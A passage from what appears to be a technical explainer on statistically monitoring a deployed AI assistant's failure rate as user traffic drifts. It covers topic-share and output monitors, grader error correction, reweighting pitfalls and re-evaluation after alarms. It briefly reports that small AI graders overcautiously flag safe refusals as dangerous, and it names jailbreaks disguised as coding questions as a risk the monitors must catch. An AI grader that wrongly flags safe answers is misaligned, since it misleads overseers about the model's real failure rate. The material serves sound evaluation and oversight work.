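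The saving can be much larger when the developer knows which topic to suspect. In the worst case, the model fails on 2% of medication questions and on nothing else, so the overall failure rate is 4 in 10,000. With the threshold of 18.4, the developer would have to grade about 240,000 randomly chosen outputs, but only about 4,700 medication answers, to show that this rate exceeds the promised 2 in 10,000. A monitor of topic shares shows the developer which topic to suspect.

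### Separating changed inputs from changed behavior

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tolerate mild changes in the inputs and to find the cause of more serious ones. It runs two conformal test martingales, the bets against unchanged data described earlier. The main one uses the model's errors, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual cost, and the other uses only the inputs.

When the input martingale passes a preset level, the main martingale starts using reweighted old data. A classifier estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and that ratio sets the weight of each old case. If the model still behaves the same way on each kind of input, its new errors should look like the reweighted old ones, and the main martingale then stays low.

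| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild change in inputs |
| High | High | Change in inputs too extreme for reweighting |
| Low | High | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

When both are high, the model's behavior may have changed too, and the table cannot separate the two causes.

In a test with medical spending records, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 live cases. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test with photographs of increasing brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did at the most severe level.

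WATCH also detected changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test. The difference was much smaller between versions designed for a long average run length. On the spending records, for example, their delays were 102 and 111 cases. So much of the larger gap probably came from the basic test's averaging over the period before the change. A later version of the paper added a missing condition to its theory, but this does not affect the experiments.

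WATCH doesn't save any grading, because its main martingale requires a true outcome for every live case it uses. It also doesn't test whether the pre-release bound still holds. Suppose medication questions quadruple and the assistant's failures quadruple with them. The reweighted old data would predict that increase, so if the weights are accurate, the main martingale stays low even though the failure rate may exceed the pre-release bound. This is reasonable in the paper's setting, where the model outputs a range of likely values and the method adjusts the range to suit the new inputs, but a chatbot's answer about a dose has no such range. For the assistant, WATCH would be more useful for checking the share-ratio limit's assumption that failure rates within topics have not changed.

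### When the grader is wrong more often than the model

All these methods depend on a grader to decide whether an output is a failure. When failures are rare, even a good grader can make mistakes more often than the model fails. These mistakes distort the flagged rate, which is the share of outputs the grader marks as failures, just as a classifier's mistakes distort a topic's apparent share.

The same grader as before catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the grader flags 10.9 in 10,000 outputs, and more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong. If the true rate quadruples, the flagged rate rises only to 13.6 in 10,000. Detecting that rise takes about 600,000 graded outputs instead of 72,000.

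Harmless drift can produce the same rise. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable medication answers, perhaps because it is overcautious about health, and 0.1% of other acceptable answers. If medication questions grow from 0.5% to 2% of traffic, wrong flags increase by almost 3 in 10,000 answers, slightly more than the increase from a quadrupled failure rate. An output monitor would then respond to a change in topics, which it was supposed to avoid. Dobi and colleagues report that changes in topic mix and labeling quality often cause more of the daily variation in Pinterest's estimates than sampling error does.

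Some graders are far worse than this. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared small open models with human graders on 194 answers and found false-positive rates of 24% to 50%. The models often marked an answer as dangerous when it mentioned a risk but declined to give harmful advice.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting raw scores for the grader's error rates. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

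true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false-positive rate)

As with topic shares, the correction is only as accurate as the error rates put into it. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 1 in 10,000, people would have to check about 380,000 acceptable outputs.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The method estimates the grader's error rates from a small human-graded sample. It then allows for errors in those estimates by lowering the threshold, which is the flagged rate at which a model passes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one of 1,000 outputs that people judged acceptable. For a limit of 2 in 10,000, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so even a model with no flagged outputs would not pass. The method suits higher limits,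 such as the 25% used in one of the paper's main examples.

A grader can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model grader for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true defect rate from a count of zero.

As with topic labels, the best remedy for false positives is a second check of everything flagged, in this case by people. At a true rate of 4 in 10,000, the grader in the example would then need about 80,000 outputs to reveal the rise, rather than 72,000, because it misses a tenth of the failures. It would flag about 110 outputs, which people could review in a day or two. After an alert, Pinterest similarly relabels the same sample and sends experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate. To estimate how many failures the grader misses,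 people also have to check some outputs that it passed.

### Which monitor should lead

For the assistant's rare failures, the developer should rely mainly on monitoring prompts. Suppose the developer checks 10,000 prompts or outputs a day, and the failure rate jumps to 4 in 10,000 because of medication questions. The model then fails 400 times a day across all traffic. The topic monitor, which checks prompts, raises an alarm after about 60 failures, and the output monitor raises one after about 2,900.

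The lack of an alarm from the output monitor is also weak evidence that the promise still holds. The alarm sounds when the *lower* bound on the failure rate passes the limit, but the promise depends on the *upper* bound. After a day of 10,000 random outputs without a failure, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, which is still above the promised 2 in 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas would call a shift benign if the failure rate has not risen, but for a safety promise the developer also needs enough evidence that the rate has not risen.

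Graded outputs should be the main trigger for re-evaluation when failures are common. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 4% takes only about 700 graded outputs, half the number of prompts needed to detect the rise in medication questions. At these rates, grading is practical and avoids most alarms about harmless drift.

Graded outputs should also be the main evidence for changes that can't be detected from topic shares, such as new model weights, a broken search tool or a jailbreak that looks like a coding question. The developer should keep grading a random sample even when every topic share is stable, and grade additional outputs from any topic that triggers a warning. The additional outputs must be kept separate from the random sample or weighted to correct for oversampling, because otherwise every warning would raise the measured failure rate.

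If the developer can grade all million outputs a day, the choice matters less. The output monitor would then take about two hours to detect a rise from 1 to 4 in 10,000, as long as people keep up with the roughly 1,000 false flags a day.

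## Re-evaluating after an alarm

After an alarm, the developer has to find out whether traffic really changed and, if so, whether the tests still support the promised failure rate. The steps, in order, are:

1. Rule out a fault in the logging or the topic classifier.
2. Find which topics moved.
3. Recalculate the bound for the new mix and compare it with the promise.
4. If the bound is too high, run new tests on the topics that grew.
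5. Make the enlarged test set the new reference sample.

The first three steps need no new tests, and they often show that none are necessary.

### Ruling out a fault

A change in the data can come from users or from a broken pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because the software fails to match some users to their records and fills in zeros. The data look the same in both cases, but only people who really listen less are more likely to cancel.

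Suppose the measured share of medication questions among the hypothetical assistant's prompts doubles to 1%. Missing log entries could cause this only if the log had lost about half of all prompts, and the developer would notice that immediately by comparing the log with the number of requests served. Duplicates are harder to notice. If the logging software records 5,000 medication questions twice, the total rises by only 0.5%, so the developer has to look for repeated entries.

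The developer can check the classifier by running it on the stored reference sample again. If it no longer labels the same prompts as medication, someone has changed the tools. This check misses a classifier that mislabels new kinds of prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a safety classifier's accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% without any error signal until true labels arrive. People should therefore read a couple of hundred of the prompts newly labeled as medication.

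Some faults change the model's input as well as the log. For example, an app update might cut off the first line of every message, so that the model receives "How much can I take?" without the name of the drug. The failure rate may have changed even though users have not, and the remedy is to repair the app.

### Finding what moved

If the change is real, the developer ranks topics by live share divided by number of tests, and breaks down the growth of the top few by customer, app, language and subtopic. The size of a change alone doesn't reliably show how much it matters, and a problem that looks smaller can matter more, as medication does for the assistant. Leest and colleagues introduced five faults into the streaming data over twelve weeks. In week 6, a large share of user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions.

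With medication at 2% of traffic, the share-ratio limit is 4 in 10,000, twice the promised rate. If the limit had stayed below 2 in 10,000, the developer could have recorded the new figure and stopped here.

### Why reweighting the old results can mislead

An alternative to running new tests is to reuse the old results with *importance weighting*. This method weights each result by its topic's share ratio, so that the tests have the same mix of topics as live traffic. Each of the assistant's medication tests then counts 4 times, and every other test counts 0.985 times.

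Statisticians measure the cost of uneven weights with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 30,000, and their squares add up to 150 × 4² + 29,850 × 0.985² ≈ 31,360. The effective sample size is therefore about 28,700, so the developer seems to have lost only 4% of the tests. With a sample size of 28,700, the rule of three gives a bound of 1.04 in 10,000.

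This bound is too low. The effective sample size correctly describes the precision of a weighted average when failures are about equally common in heavily and lightly weighted tests. But if all the failures concern medication, only the 150 medication tests can reveal them. A model that fails on slightly more than 0.5% of medication questions and on nothing else has a live failure rate just above 1.04 in 10,000 and a 46% chance of passing all 150 tests. For a bound with 95% confidence, that chance should be at most 5%.

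*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small. When failures are rare, weighting can fail even with a large effective sample size. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that large weights on rare samples can make a weighted average unstable even if the weights reproduce the new mix, and mentions capping them as one remedy. But a cap can hide the danger by undercounting the prompts that have grown most. Leest and colleagues cap weights at 5 in their main experiments. With that cap, questions about children's doses, which grew 12-fold in the earlier example, would count for less than half of what they should.

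When a test run has no failures, the weighted failure rate and its measured variance are both zero whatever the weights are, so error bars based on that variance have zero width. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains that weighted results do not follow the simple pass-or-fail distribution, and uses an upper limit that also depends on the largest weight. The empirical Bernstein bound, a standard limit of this type, gives about 11 in 10,000 for the assistant. It is valid, but almost three times as high as the share-ratio limit.

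Reweighting works better when failures are common and the change really comes from users. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate their classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. When they simulated less active users, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed no change. When they simulated missing records, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the one that assumed no change. Reweighting had treated active listeners with missing records as people who had stopped listening.

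### Adding 459 medication prompts

A small number of new tests can restore the bound. The 29,850 tests on other topics should make up 98% of the new test set, so the whole set needs about 29,850/0.98 ≈ 30,459 prompts, of which 609 concern medication. The developer already has 150 of these and needs 459 more. If the model passes them all, the zero-failure formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/30,459) ≈ 0.98 in 10,000

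This takes 1.5% as many tests as starting again. Another 150 clean medication tests would be enough to meet the promise of 2 in 10,000 but would leave no room for further growth.

The extra tests are also likely to expose a real weakness. A model that fails on 1 in 100 medication questions had a 22% chance of passing all 150 original tests but has only a 1% chance of passing all 459 extra ones.

The zero-failure formula originally assumed that the developer draws every prompt at random from the whole traffic mix. Here the developer fixes the number of prompts in each topic instead. The formula still holds if those numbers match the live shares. Suppose the test set has n prompts, with nq₁ on the first topic, nq₂ on the second, and so on. The probability that the model passes them all is

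(1 − f₁)^(nq₁) × (1 − f₂)^(nq₂) × … = [(1 − f₁)^q₁ × (1 − f₂)^q₂ × …]^n

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the topics' pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which here is Σ qᵢ(1 − fᵢ) = 1 − G. Therefore

probability of a clean run ≤ (1 − G)^n

If the live failure rate G is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the right-hand side is below 5%, as for a random sample, so the bound holds with at least 95% confidence. Rounding to whole prompts changes the bound by far less than 1%.

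### What the repair assumes

The proof assumes that each topic has a single failure rate across the old tests, the new tests and live traffic. So the test prompts within each topic must be like those users send now, and the model must behave as it did in the old tests. If the release log shows new weights, a new system prompt or a new tool, the developer has to run the old prompts through the current version and grade the new answers.

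The assumption about prompts is doubtful when a topic has grown quickly. In the earlier example, only 30 of the 150 medication tests concerned children, but questions about children later made up 1.2% of all traffic and questions about adults 0.8%. A random sample of 459 live medication questions would include about 275 about children. Even with the 30 old tests, that is too few, and the limit would be about 1.2 in 10,000. If the developer instead chooses 335 questions about children and 124 about adults, the old and new tests together match the split in live traffic, and the limit stays just under 1 in 10,000. This requires no extra tests, so it is worth looking for subtopics before sampling.

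If the old medication prompts no longer seem typical, the developer can discard them and draw 609 new ones. This takes 150 more tests, but the other three topics still rely on old prompts. If privacy rules prevent using real prompts, the developer can generate artificial ones to match live labels, as ProxyDrift does, but must then assume the model fails on them as often as on real ones.

Running each of the 150 old prompts four more times would produce 600 new answers, but it isn't a substitute for testing new prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

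### If the new tests find failures

With one failure among the 30,459 tests, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1.56 in 10,000, which is within the promised rate. With two failures, it is 2.07 in 10,000, just above that rate. A 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding shows that these bounds remain valid when each topic's share of the test prompts matches its share of live prompts. If the model fails on 1 in 100 medication questions, there is a 94% chance that the 459 new tests will turn up at least two failures.

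The developer must not drop the failed prompts or keep adding tests until the bound looks acceptable, because either would make the stated confidence false. The developer also needs to fix the size of any second batch in advance and give that batch its own share of the error allowance, which is explained below.

It is usually better to fix the weakness, but changing the model means running the whole test set again and replacing any prompts the developer used to develop the fix. Rerunning a failed prompt once is a poor check. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts that passed brief safety tests often failed intermittently when repeated, and that most measured failure rates settled only after about 20 to 50 answers. If a prompt still fails 5% of the time, it has a 95% chance of passing one recheck but only an 8% chance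 of passing all 50.

### If the topic is new

If the growing topic was never tested, all of its traffic counts as possible failures. For example, if questions about pets' medicines reach 0.1% of the assistant's traffic, the limit on the failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000.

Thirty tests about pets, all passed, are enough to bring the topic's share of the test set up to 0.1%, matching its share of traffic, and return the bound to 1 in 10,000. Thirty passes are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% on questions about pets, but at 0.1% of traffic, even that rate would add only about 1 failure per 10,000 prompts. Once the topic reaches 0.2% of traffic, 30 tests are too few to support the bound. The developer should therefore write several hundred tests for a topic that is growing or one where a failure could be fatal.

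### Setting the new reference

Once the developer has recomputed the bound using the enlarged test set, that set becomes the reference sample. Medication prompts now make up 2% of the test set, and they can reach about 4% of traffic before the limit passes 2 in 10,000 again. The trigger points for the other topics barely change. The developer restarts the running sums from zero and multiplies the shares in the medication monitor by four, because medication's share of the test set has quadrupled. This raises the tolerated share from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the share the monitor is set to detect from 1% to 4%.

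Replacing the reference with recent traffic just to silence an alarm would hide the drift and leave the bound unsupported. The developer should archive each old reference with its bound and dates, so that others can check which bound applied when.

The extra tests do no harm if the drift reverses. If medication falls back to 0.5% of traffic after a flu season, the formula with test counts again gives 1 in 10,000.

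### Dividing the error allowance

A bound stated with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If a developer states ten such bounds from separate sets of tests, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. For all ten to hold with 95% confidence, their individual error probabilities must add up to no more than 5%.

The table shows three ways to divide the 5%, and how many clean tests each bound then needs to reach 1 in 10,000. The middle column gives bound number k an error probability of 5%/(k(k + 1)), and these add up to no more than 5% however many bounds follow.

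| Bound | Ten equal parts | 5%/(k(k + 1)) | Half the previous part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 53,000 | 36,900 | 36,900 |
| 2nd | 53,000 | 47,900 | 43,800 |
| 3rd | 53,000 | 54,800 | 50,800 |
| 10th | 53,000 | 77,000 | 99,300 |

Equal parts suit a developer who knows roughly how many re-evaluations to expect, but nothing is left after the tenth. The split in the middle column never runs out, and its overhead grows slowly.

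Recalculating the limit for a new traffic mix needs no new allowance if it uses the same clean tests, because the restrictions those tests place on the topics' failure rates apply to every mix at once.

Clean tests can also be added to earlier clean tests without lowering the confidence level, as long as the failure rates within topics stay the same. For any given failure rates, the chance that every test so far has been clean can only fall as tests accumulate. A zero-failure bound can be wrong only once that chance is below 5%. Any later wrong bound also requires a clean run up to that point, so the chance of ever stating a wrong bound stays below 5%. The assistant's launch bound and its repaired bound therefore hold jointly with 95% confidence, without splitting the 5% error allowance between them.

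This exception ends with the first failure or the first change to the model. A cautious developer can prepare by using 2.5% for the clean sequence and reserving 2.5%. The repaired bound is then 1.2 in 10,000.

### While the tests run

The old bound is still correct for the old mix of prompts, but it no longer describes live traffic. Until the re-evaluation is finished, the developer can publish the recalculated limit. If medication prompts made up 0.9% of traffic when the alarm came, that limit is 1.8 in 10,000 and the promise still holds. If they made up 2%, the limit is 4 in 10,000, and the developer should say that the promise is suspended. In that case the tests cannot rule out that the model is failing more often, but they do not show that it is. If the model itself has changed, the old tests provide no interim limit.

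Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback and warning people who rely on the model's predictions. As a fallback, the assistant could answer some medication questions with a fixed message that refers people to a pharmacist. If this covers half of them, the model answers medication questions in 1% of traffic, and the limit falls to 2 in 10,000. Referring only the questions about children has the same effect, because questions about adults have a share ratio of 2. The developer has to allow for questions that the classifier misses. If the classifier recognizes 90% of medication questions and the assistant refers all of those, the model still answers the other 10%, which make up 0.2% of traffic. That is below the tested share.

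Referring half the medication questions to pharmacists turns away 10,000 questions a day, and some people will guess a dose instead of calling one. The restriction can be short, since 459 tests take only days. If a new customer caused the growth, delaying that customer's launch affects fewer people. The developer could also send medication questions to an older model, provided that model has enough clean medication tests of its own.

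### What published rules require

Current rules and company frameworks call for reassessment after some changes in use, but the provisions described here name no numerical drift trigger. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models, published online by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to update their model reports when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include a material change in use and developments that undermine the external validity of evaluations, or how well the results apply outside the tests. It also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the law in other ways, and enforcement starts on August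 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers significant changes in deployment conditions that make existing safety reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk may no longer hold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the reassessment of later model versions to material gains in capability, not to changes in what users ask. These documents concern severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a developer who promises a rate of everyday failures has to set its own trigger.
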